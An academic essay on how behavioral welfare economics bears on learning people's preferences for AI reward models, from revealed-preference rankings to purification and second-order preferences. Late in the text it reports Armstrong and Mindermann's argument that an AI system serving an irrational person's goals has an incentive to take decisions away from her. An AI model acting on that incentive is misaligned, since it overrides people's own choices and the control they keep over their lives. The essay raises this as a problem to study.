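Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, encountered this problem in ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Because the shoppers hadn't faced every possible set of options, P* had cycles for 19% of them, though ordinary revealed preference had cycles for all of them. Bouacida and Martin also had to add to the definition the condition that the person chose x at least once when y was available. Without it, if a person never chose either of two options when both were available, each would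 rank above the other.

Bernheim and Rangel proved that P* is the most detailed ranking that never contradicts the person's choices. If another ranking put M above H where P* does not, it would imply that she chose against her interests at least once, because in some situation she chose H when M was available.

The drawback is that one contrary choice is enough to leave a pair of options unranked, and adding more situations can only remove rankings. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with solving this by going with whichever option the person chooses more often. First, observers can invent any number of slightly different frames, so there is no natural way to count them. Second, people may decide best in a frame that is rare.

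Still, P* can rank many pairs in practice. Bouacida and Martin also used an experiment in which 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu. About half the students made choices that formed cycles. For these students, P* ranked 80% of pairs on average, though for 9% of them it ranked half or fewer. For the grocery shoppers, the average was 99.2%. These figures probably overstate how well P* guides choices that depend on presentation, because the students saw each menu only once, which gave the experiment little chance to detect choices that change with presentation order.

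### Choices that do not count

Bernheim and Rangel allow for error by letting the observer exclude some situations, mainly those in which the person misperceived her options. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, or predicted the consequences wrongly. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right, even though they know which side the British drive on. The observer should disregard that choice and go by what the visitors do when they notice the traffic.

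Suppose that when the doctor is listed first, the patient stops reading after that entry and afterwards can't say how accurate the machine is. The observer can exclude the choices she made from that list. The other column then ranks all three arrangements, with M first, V second and H last. If she can recall the accuracy figures whichever order she saw, both columns count, and together they rank only V and H.

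Bernheim later connected this rule to the difference between ends and means. He calls a judgement about ends *direct* and a judgement about means *indirect*. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. Her indirect judgement about the box was mistaken, but nothing is wrong with her taste in fruit. He argues that behavioural economics has given reason to doubt only indirect judgements, so he defers to people's direct judgements and their correctly informed indirect judgements.

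On his account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and chooses differently when she understands them correctly. For example, someone may offer less for $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days than for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days, though both pay about the same. The lower offer alone doesn't show a mistake, but if she also fails a test on compound interest, the observer can disregard her price for the investment and use her price for the plain promise.

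Under these conditions, the patient who trusts the machine at t = 0.9 but misunderstands the comparison has made a mistake only if she switches once she understands the comparison. The patient with t = 0.6 has made no mistake if her trust fits the information she has, even if the makers' description is true. An assistant can give her new evidence, which creates a new choice situation, but her earlier choice was still reasonable.

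The choices that remain may still conflict, and Bernheim doesn't try to reconcile them. He doubts that people have a complete set of "true preferences", so two conflicting choices may both deserve respect. He shows that P* is the only ranking that has no cycles, agrees with every unambiguous choice, and never implies that a choice the observer decided to count was a mistake.

### Does the observer's judgement come back in?

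An observer who can exclude choices could get the ranking he wants. If he thinks patients are irrational about machines, he could call every refusal a misunderstanding. He could also change the ranking by redescribing the options. Suppose a patient's choice depends on whether an appointment is labeled "AI". If the observer treats the label as a frame, her choices conflict and the options are unranked, but if he treats it as a feature of the appointment, she is choosing between different things and her choices don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that observers may classify such details differently.

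The patient might settle the conflict herself by choosing which of her choices should count. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that this would be just another choice in another situation. This choice resolves the conflict only if the observer gives it priority, and asking her to choose whether it should have priority raises the same problem.

In reply to the worry about power, they say the observer must establish as fact that the person misunderstood the options, using evidence that other people can check. He also can't replace her choice with his own ideal, because the ranking still has to come from her other choices.

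Bernheim has held other economists to this rule. Raj Chetty and colleagues found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and they treated purchases made without such tags as mistakes. Bernheim objected that they had not shown any misunderstanding, since their own survey found that shoppers knew about the tax.

I find no way to make the reply fully general, because trust is harder to check than arithmetic.

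An observer must judge how much trust a patient's information deserves before he can say that a patient with t = 0.5 has misread it. Bernheim and Rangel also let observers treat a situation as "provisionally suspect" without hard evidence if reasonable people would agree. The makers of a diagnostic machine may be too quick to assume such agreement, but anyone who disagrees can restore the excluded choices and see how the ranking changes.

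Other critics reject the standard itself. Cass Sunstein's 2020 article, also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that the presumption in favour of choice should give way when the ends people choose make their lives go badly, for instance when they die early and get too little in return. The framework cannot satisfy him, because it is designed to protect a well-informed choice of ends. Robert Sugden objects from the opposite direction and prefers a standard based on people's opportunities. Bernheim responds to Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021).

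### Training on a partial ranking

To apply this view to a reward model, developers would show people the same pair of options in more than one frame and record the frame of each choice. They would then train the model only on pairs where a person's choice stayed the same in every frame.

For the patient in the table, only the choice of V over H would remain. Ordinary training would also use her choices between M and H, so the result would depend on how often the interface lists the doctor first, even though the patient and the options stay the same. If half the records list the doctor first, she chooses each option half the time and the fitted gap is zero. If 80% do, she chooses the doctor 80% of the time, and the doctor's fitted score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher than the machine's.

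Leaving out the flipped pairs removes this distortion, but a single-score model still assigns M a score. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), preference training identifies differences in reward only for the comparisons that the data cover. The gap between M and H would therefore depend on factors such as the model's starting point and how it generalises from other options. To respect the partial ranking, the system needs a way to abstain. For example, developers could train a separate model for each frame and have the system act on a preference only when all the models agree.

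The size of the gap is also a problem. When only V over H is left in the data, the Bradley-Terry fit keeps improving as V's lead grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. P* shows that V is better but not by how much, so developers would have to limit the gap some other way.

The loss of coverage could be large, according to some evidence from AI models that make comparisons themselves. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), such models decided 8% to 84% of items by order, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. *AesRM* (2026) reports that changing the order reversed one general video reward model's preference on about 30% of pairs in one benchmark and 10% in another. Stronger models don't necessarily solve the problem, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested. Human annotators may reverse their choices more or less often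 than these models.

The lost pairs are also not a random sample. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that order affects AI judges most when two answers are close in quality. Losing such a pair matters little if the options serve the person's end about equally well. But a patient may find the machine and the doctor about equally appealing even though their accuracy differs by ten points, and then the missing comparison matters to her.

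Collecting more data can make coverage worse. Suppose an annotator firmly prefers x to y but clicks the wrong option 5% of the time, and a single wrong click is enough to keep x from ranking above y. The chance of at least one wrong click is about 10% if she sees the pair twice and about 40% if she sees it ten times. Developers could ignore a few contrary choices, but they would have to decide how many, and they would again be judging by frequency.

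Another way to keep flipped pairs is to average over the two orders. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Write s(A, B) for its score when A comes first, with a positive score favouring A. The score then splits into two parts:

content part = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

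In that evaluator, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Suppose a similar evaluator favours the machine by 3 points when the machine comes first, and the doctor by 1 point when the doctor comes first. The content part then favours the machine by 1 point, and the order part favours whichever comes first by 2 points. Training on the content part would rank the machine above the doctor, whereas P* leaves them unranked.

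Averaging choices across the two orders makes sense if coming first raises the appeal of either option by the same amount. But if a patient reads carefully in one order and skims in the other, the average gives her careless choice as much weight as her informed one. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, developers could discard the careless choice.

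## The view that the choice is a mistake to be corrected

Discarding a patient's careless choice leaves a gap in the record, which Bernheim and Rangel accept. Many behavioural economists want to fill it. They treat a poor choice as a flawed attempt to get something the person wants, work out what she would have chosen without the flaw, and count that as her preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. If the patient wants an accurate diagnosis and picks the doctor only because she wrongly doubts that the machine works, her purified preference is for the machine.

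### When choices are a poor guide to interests

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative* preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two coincide when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but they probably differ when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. So a worker who wants a safe retirement may buy the shares because she wrongly believes they are the safer investment.

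Such gaps are more likely when people accept a default, face complicated options, have little experience of the results, or are exposed to marketing, and when a choice's harms and benefits come at different times. Most of this applies to the patient, who has rarely used a diagnostic machine, may not understand it, and hears about it from its makers. These are only warning signs, though, and she may still have chosen well.

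Defaults show how large the gap can be. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. Laibson (2010) gives round participation rates for a typical firm after a year: 40% if workers have to sign up, 50% if signing up means ticking a box, 70% if they have to decide one way or the other, and 90% if the firm enrols them. He then asks which figure is the normative preference. A purifier has to answer that question, whereas the P* ranking would leave joining and not joining unranked for every worker whose choice changes with the set-up.

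Timing can make one person's choices conflict in the same way. Suppose an unpleasant medical test causes a patient 4 units of discomfort and brings 6 units of benefit shortly afterwards. She gives anything that isn't immediate half weight. A month ahead, the test is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = +1 to her, so she books it. On the day, it is worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, so she cancels. Beshears and colleagues use the same numbers for an investment, and conclude that we can't tell from choices alone which preference is normative.

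Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a standard for such cases in *Nudge* (2008). They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They do not question people's ends, though Sunstein later argued that some ends make lives go badly.

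### Inferring the goal behind a flawed plan

AI researchers have turned this idea into a method. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually on the assumption that she acts almost optimally apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replaced the near-perfect chooser with someone who can hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. In their model,

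P(action) is proportional to exp(α × expected utility)

where α measures how reliably she picks the option that looks best to her. With two options this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but expected utility depends on her own beliefs and her own impatience. The algorithm goes through many combinations of wants, beliefs and biases. It calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each one, and multiplies that by how plausible the combination was beforehand.

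In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Unless her choices are very random, the best explanation is that she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. In another example, a walker heads towards a noodle shop, which is closed, and ends up at the café. If she probably thought the shop was open, she probably wanted noodles.

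Evans and colleagues then compared their model with human judges. In the example, a woman eats at the donut store on two trips and at the café on a third, when she takes a longer route that avoids passing a donut store. A model that doesn't include temptation infers that she prefers donuts, because she chose them more often. Their model gives the café a 59% probability of being her preference. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points. This suggests that many people don't simply count choices, though the margin is too wide to establish a majority for the café.

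Plans also fail because people don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies this with puzzles in which an agent needs keys to reach a gem. In one, the agent gets stuck because it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, instead of collecting two other keys first. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the agent wanted something else.

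Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume instead that the agent searches a limited number of possibilities, carries out a partial plan, and plans again. Their algorithm simulates such plans for each gem and rates a gem as more likely to be the goal when its plans match the agent's moves. The wasted key then becomes evidence that the agent wants the blue gem. The algorithm inferred goals more accurately than a standard method that allows only for random slips, often with far less computation.

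Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) does not require a fixed list of goals. In a game of spelling words with blocks, its algorithm proposes "pink" as a goal after someone puts an *i* on an *n*. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) draws on the idea that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation because their attention is limited. This idea would fit the patient who fixed on the machine's bad case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related way to infer what a person wants together with how hard she finds it to gather information.

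Mistakes can even help the observer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that irrational behaviour can make rewards easier to infer if the observer models the irrationality correctly. Alice's route suggests why, since it shows that she likes both the café and the donuts, whereas with perfect self-control she would have revealed only her favourite.

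People also get better at choosing with experience. Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, probably because they are inexperienced, not because they want to pay more. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They assume either that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, or that her behaviour settles into the familiar pattern of good choices with random slips. They prove that some methods then have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. An observer can't count on such learning when a choice is rare, as when a patient faces a serious diagnosis only once or twice in her life.

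### Why predicting behaviour is not enough

Most systems that learn from behaviour have no model of the mind that produced it. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that more data won't make up for this. They compare interpreting behaviour to interpreting sonar. A submarine's crew needs the physics of sound in water to turn an echo's return time into a distance, and developers need psychology to work out from a click what the person wanted. They call this an *inversion problem* because developers have to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state.

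In one example, a smart pantry restocks whatever its owner eats. She keeps only a few small bags of Doritos in the house because she knows she will finish any bag in front of her. The pantry learns that she eats them and orders bigger bags. Its predictions are good, but she eats more than she wants to. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that algorithms fail to reflect what users want when biases affect the behaviour they learn from.

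Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race in the United States, or another religion in India, even after accounting for users' interest in the content. When asked, users said they wanted to see posts from friends inside and outside their own group about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more slowly, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks, which users would not endorse on reflection.

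The same problem could affect the diagnostic machine. Developers usually train medical systems on doctors' diagnoses of past cases, and some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift. A system that copies their diagnoses also copies the errors they make when tired. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no medical algorithm that corrects for fatigue, and say that most developers don't even record how long the doctor had been working.

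Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading to the end. Developers could also survey a small group of users about what they want, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. Search engines similarly allow for people's habit of clicking whatever comes first. But even slow behaviour can be biased. To estimate what someone would do without bias, developers need a mathematical model of the bias, and Kleinberg and colleagues say psychology mostly lacks such models. They also treat the deliberate self as the one whose wishes count, which is an assumption about values that behaviour can't confirm.

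### Opposite goals that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that such assumptions almost entirely determine what an observer concludes a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

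At least three combinations fit the patient who chooses the doctor.

| What she wants | How she reasons | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate diagnosis | Misjudges the machine, then picks the option that seems best for her goal | Chooses the doctor |
| Human contact | Judges the machine correctly, then picks the option that seems best for her goal | Chooses the doctor |
| A wrong diagnosis | Misjudges the machine, then picks the option that seems worst for her goal | Chooses the doctor |

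The last row is absurd, but no behaviour can rule it out, because it reverses both the goal and the reasoning of the first row and so predicts the same choice in every situation. The formula used by Evans and colleagues has the same symmetry, because (−α) × (−expected utility) equals α × expected utility. They avoid the problem by requiring α to be zero or greater, which assumes that people don't systematically work against themselves.

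Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is more general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. An adviser who takes all the goals seriously can't limit the damage much either. If he tosses a coin between the doctor and the machine, he gives the wrong advice half the time, whichever one she wants.

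When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. This measure doesn't separate the first and last rows of the table, because a program that picks the highest number is about as long as one that picks the lowest, and "accuracy" is about as easy to define as "error".

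Simplicity also favours some empty explanations. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any explanation of her behaviour must also reproduce it when run, so it must be about that long or longer. The explanation "she wants to do exactly what she does" needs only that program and a few extra bits, so it is close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation also has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are.

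Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this extra information is substantial. One of their reasons is that biases are irregular. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Even if the sensible explanation were short, its reversed twin would be about as short. The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation is sensible.

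A plausible but wrong assumption can do as much harm as an absurd one. Suppose patients choose the machine only 12% of the time. Under the choice formula used earlier, they act as if the machine were ten percentage points worse than the doctor. A developer who assumes that everyone trusts the makers' description will infer that patients would give up 20 points of accuracy to see a human. Another who assumes that patients care only about accuracy will infer that their trust is t = 0.5. Both models fit the choices perfectly, and more choices of the same kind would only make each developer more confident.

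If the first developer is wrong, his system sends people who want only accuracy to a doctor who is right ten percentage points less often. If the second is wrong, his system tells people who value human care that they have made a mistake and steers them to an option that is ten points worse by their own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that an AI system that serves an irrational person's goals has a reason to take decisions away from her. It can pursue those goals better than she does, so every mistake it attributes to her makes taking control look more helpful. They admit that their framework cannot represent the value of her making up her own mind.

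### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite evidence that even 18-month-old infants help adults whose plans have failed. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A developer can build such assumptions into a system too. The assumption that people rarely try to defeat their own goals rules out the explanation that the patient wants a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't help to decide whether the patient is acting from distrust or from a preference for human care.

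Stronger assumptions can make it possible to separate a person's goals from her false beliefs, but they may not hold. To do this, Marklund and Van Roy assume that she prefers one clip of behaviour to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. They also assume that she expects the effects of any clip to wear off eventually. The second assumption fails for a patient who fears that a missed diagnosis will do permanent harm.

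Another way to separate the explanations is to find out what the patient believes. Asking her is simplest, but her answer is also behaviour that an observer has to interpret. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin infer beliefs from bets. An observer could offer the patient a choice between $10 if the machine's diagnosis is right and $10 with some known probability. If she switches between the two bets when the known probability is 70%, she thinks the machine is right 70% of the time, which corresponds to t = 0.5. If the machine is actually right 90% of the time, Kőszegi and Rabin say she has revealed a mistaken belief. They then work out what she would have chosen if she had believed 90%.

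Bernheim's test is more lenient, because he would not call her choice a mistake if 70% was a fair reading of the information she had. The bet also assumes that she cares only about the money. If she dislikes relying on machines, she may also dislike betting on them, which would make her belief look lower than it is.

Even a correct measure of a patient's belief doesn't reveal everything she wants, because a patient with t = 0.5 has enough reason to choose the doctor whether or not she also values human care.

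The most useful evidence is what a patient chooses after someone has verified the machine's record for her. Suppose half the patients distrust the machine at t = 0.5 and want only accuracy, while the other half trust it fully and would give up 20 points to see a human. Before the verification, both groups choose the machine 12% of the time. Afterwards, if everyone believes the verification, the first group chooses it 88% of the time and the second still chooses it 12% of the time. A patient who now picks the machine is therefore 88% likely to be one of those who distrusted it.

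A patient's choice to stay with the doctor is harder to interpret, because she may not have believed or absorbed the evidence. Beshears and colleagues give more weight to informed choices, but they warn that a little education often has no effect. In one study, employees received a two-page survey explaining that they were missing matching contributions from their employer, but it didn't lead them to join the plan. A leaflet about the machine's accuracy might do no better, so if a patient reads one and still refuses the machine, that is weak evidence that she prefers human care.

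Armstrong and Mindermann would add that informed choices need interpreting too. They imagine Alice playing poker with Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think that the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. They accept that in practice we could tell which by watching her play when she knows his hand. But that test assumes that she wants the same thing whether or not she can see his cards. In the patient's case, we have to make the modest assumption, which most people would accept, that reading the evidence changed her belief about the machine but not her wish for human care.

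Beshears and colleagues propose that governments give advice only when different measures of what people want tend to agree, and that people remain free to ignore it. When the measures conflict, governments should stay out of the decision. An AI adviser that followed the same rule would stay silent in many cases where the patient's stated end and her choice disagree.

### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

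Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to purification even when the evidence is good. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purifiers try to work out what this inner agent wants, but psychologists have no account of how it reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Appealing to the mind's slower, more reflective processes doesn't help, because nobody has shown that these could produce a complete set of preferences by themselves.

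Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Under Thaler and Sunstein's standard, we ask what he would choose with perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he has the same feelings as Joe, so he is still drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently. If his reasons don't settle the matter, he makes no error by following that inclination. His choice can then depend on the display too, and there is no hidden preference to discover.

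They make a similar point about an experiment with coffee mugs. People who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from that which figure is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues do accept purification in some cases. For example, energy companies may sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by cost and customers want to pay less. A patient who cares only about accuracy is in much the same position. We can say that a machine serves her better if it is right more often, without assuming that there is a rational agent inside her.

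The objection is much stronger if she also values human care. Suppose she would give up four points of accuracy to see a doctor when the choice is framed one way, and ten when it is framed another way. Correcting her belief about the machine doesn't show which figure is right. Purification can therefore correct her estimate of how well each option serves an end, but it may be unable to determine how much one end matters relative to another.

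According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), the critique has not persuaded defenders of purification. They can say that a purified preference is a standard that an observer constructs, and that it doesn't have to exist in Joe's head. This reply removes the implausible psychology but weakens the claim that Joe is better off as judged by himself. If SuperReasoner has to invent a preference between cake and fruit to be consistent, it is hard to see why that preference should bind Joe.

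Hausman can offer a different defence, because he treats preferences as evidence about a person's well-being and doesn't think that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. Purifying preferences therefore only has to improve the evidence. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues for a less demanding standard than perfect rationality, based on what people would prefer if they were informed. The patient who misjudges the machine needs only better information to meet that standard. Purifiers could also accept that some preferences depend on context, and correct only the choices that rest on a false belief or a failed calculation.

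*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) would involve the person in the correction. It proposes that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people approach what they would choose with their most considered judgement and all the information available at the time. An assistant might show the patient the machine's record, point out that her choice conflicts with her own estimate, and let her decide again. This would catch a mistaken belief or an arithmetic error, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess her goal from one choice. But it might not settle how much accuracy she would give up to see a human. She could accept a loss of four points after one careful conversation and ten after another, without making a mistake in either.

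## The view that people's preferences about their own preferences should decide

After one conversation, a patient would give up four points of accuracy to see a doctor; after another, she would give up ten. She may still have an opinion about which answer to go by. If she trusts the machine at t = 0.9, the first answer favours the machine, by 86% to 84%, and the second favours the doctor, by 90% to 86%. She might put her wish for a human doctor down to nerves and be glad to lose it, or she might think less of herself if she stopped caring who examined her.

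A *second-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. Preferences between the options themselves, such as the doctor and the machine, are *first-order*. Some philosophers and economists think second-order preferences should settle conflicts between first-order ones.

### Rankings of rankings

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version of this idea in 1971. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* summarises his terms. A person may want many things at once, and her *will* is the desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and a *second-order volition* is a desire for a certain desire to be her will. A person can have a second-order desire without the matching volition. In an example of Frankfurt's, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his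 patients, but he doesn't want to act on the craving. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a *wanton*, because she doesn't care which of her desires moves her to act. A reward model trained only on choices represents everybody as a wanton, since its data show what a person chose but not whether she wanted to be moved by the desire behind that choice.

Now take a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining, and x ≻ y for "she prefers x to y". Her first-order preference is

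S ≻ A

and her second-order preference is

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1974 that preferences can themselves be among the things a person compares. A smoker can rank smoking above abstaining and still wish, without contradiction, that she ranked them the other way round.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar structure in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reviews. He objected that economists used a single ranking to represent what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks is right. Sen thought that anyone who had no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool". John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective, but his theory didn't say which to follow when they clashed. Sen proposed ranking the rankings. Someone who likes lamb best may wish that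 she liked vegetarian food better, and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. Sen also held that choices alone can't show how often people act this way, and that economists would also need introspection and discussion, which preference data usually don't include.

The three arrangements for the patient (the machine alone, the doctor alone, and the machine with a doctor's veto) can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can themselves be ranked in 720 ways. Nobody has a complete ranking of rankings in her head. People can usually state only more limited preferences about their preferences, such as "I wish I minded machines less".

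### Standing behind the end or the means

This view can favour either the end or the means, depending on which desires the person endorses. Suppose the patient with t = 0.9 would give up ten points to see a doctor, and chooses the doctor. If she disowns her wish for human care, an adviser should ignore it, and the machine is then better by 86% to 80%. If she endorses the wish, the doctor is the right choice. But she might also disown her stated end. She may want certainty because she is anxious, and after years of tests that found nothing, she may wish she could live with uncertainty. An adviser who pressed her to take the more accurate option would then be serving a desire she wishes she didn't have.

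She also has to say how much accuracy she thinks it reasonable to give up for human care. The machine is six points more accurate than the doctor, so the adviser should recommend the machine if her answer is four points and the doctor if it is eight. If she says only that she is glad she cares about human care, the adviser still doesn't know which to recommend.

In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira sorts inconsistent choices by whether the people who made them endorse them. Behavioural economists often treat any departure from stable preferences as an error, but Ferreira thinks the person who made the choice should be the first to judge whether it was one. In one of his examples, a dieter buys an ice cream on impulse and doesn't regret it after thinking it over, because the diet never reflected who he wanted to be. His impulsive choice therefore takes priority over the goal of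 the diet.

To make this precise, Ferreira has people look back on a choice and say how strongly they identify with each option they could have taken. The choice is a *self-authenticated mistake* if they identify more with some other option. It is *reflexive* if they don't identify more with any other option and they identify with what they chose at least as much as with one of the alternatives. If they have no view either way, the choice is neither.

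A patient's view of her own impatience can change how an adviser should respond when she books an unpleasant test a month ahead and cancels on the day. If she wishes she were less impatient, the adviser should give the later benefit its full weight, which makes the test worth having. If she believes in living for today, Ferreira sees much less reason to overrule her when she cancels.

Ferreira also proposes using endorsement to supplement P*, Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which leaves two options unranked if someone has chosen each over the other. For example, P* doesn't rank meat against vegetables for a meat-eater who became a vegetarian for ethical reasons. If she no longer identifies with her earlier choices, an observer can disregard them and rank vegetables above meat. Endorsement can also remove rankings. Someone who has always smoked and always wished she hadn't has chosen consistently,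 but Ferreira would not conclude that smoking is better for her. However, his refined rankings may contain cycles, and he leaves open what conditions would rule them out.

The two orders of preference often seem to conflict. Ferreira reports an experiment in which Benjamin and colleagues described pairs of options, such as a job with more sleep and a job with more pay. They asked people which option they thought they would choose, and then which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers conflicted in 28% of cases, and in 33% in a more controlled version with Cornell students. Some students said what they wanted wasn't what they should do. But one student would have chosen to secure the future or please family and friends, and expected to regret it because "life's too short". So the preference people would rather not act on is sometimes the prudent one. The choices were hypothetical,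 though, and asking both questions together may have led people to think their answers should differ.

Asking whether people endorse their choices does not correct for false beliefs. A patient who wrongly thinks the machine is right only half the time will choose the doctor and endorse that choice, so by Ferreira's definition she has made no mistake.

### Endorsement in value learning

The simplest way to use this idea in training is to ask people about choices they have already made. Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes measuring welfare by *confirmed choices*, the choices people say they would want themselves to repeat. In the example of 100 patients, 75 chose the doctor, which gave him a fitted lead of 1.10 points. Suppose everyone who chose the machine confirms that choice, but 25 of those who chose the doctor wish they hadn't. Training only on the confirmed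 choices, 50 for the doctor and 25 for the machine, cuts his lead to 0.69. If developers also counted each regretted choice as a vote for the machine, the split would be 50 to 50 and the lead would fall to zero. Developers would therefore have to decide whether a patient who regrets choosing the doctor should count as choosing the machine.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, has tried to combine preferences at every level. His 2019 research agenda starts from *partial preferences*, simple comparisons that a person makes within her mental picture of a situation, such as wishing she were rich instead of poor. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* outlines how the procedure then sorts these preferences by level and combines them from the top down, with adjustments after each level, until it produces a single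 utility function. Preferences about preferences can change the weight of ordinary ones. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences.

The patient might start by giving human care a weight of ten points. Her wish to mind machines less should lower that weight, but she hasn't said by how much, so the designer has to choose the amount. If the designer halves the weight, the doctor is worth 85% and the machine wins by one point. If the designer cuts it by a third, the doctor is worth 86.7% and wins narrowly.

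Armstrong's agenda is more definite about mistaken means. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system should count happiness and respect as his preferences. It should steer him away from that person if he is wrong about the effects.

Many preferences come to mind only when something prompts them. Armstrong therefore wants a system to estimate how a person would react to *one-step hypotheticals*, which are prompts about questions she has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Each prompt must be short and the first she gets in some period, perhaps a week, so that her reaction reflects her existing outlook rather than a course of persuasion. The system would have to predict most reactions, because nobody could ask a real person that many questions. Armstrong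 expects the answers to contradict one another depending on wording and timing. He accepts that a hypothetical may partly force her to form a preference she didn't have before.

In 2024, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed eliciting people's values and then asking them which of two values is wiser. A patient might say that she looks for reassurance when frightened but also tries to face facts, and that facing facts is wiser when the illness could be serious. An adviser learns more from this than from her choice of doctor. But people asked which value is wiser may say what they think a wise person would say.

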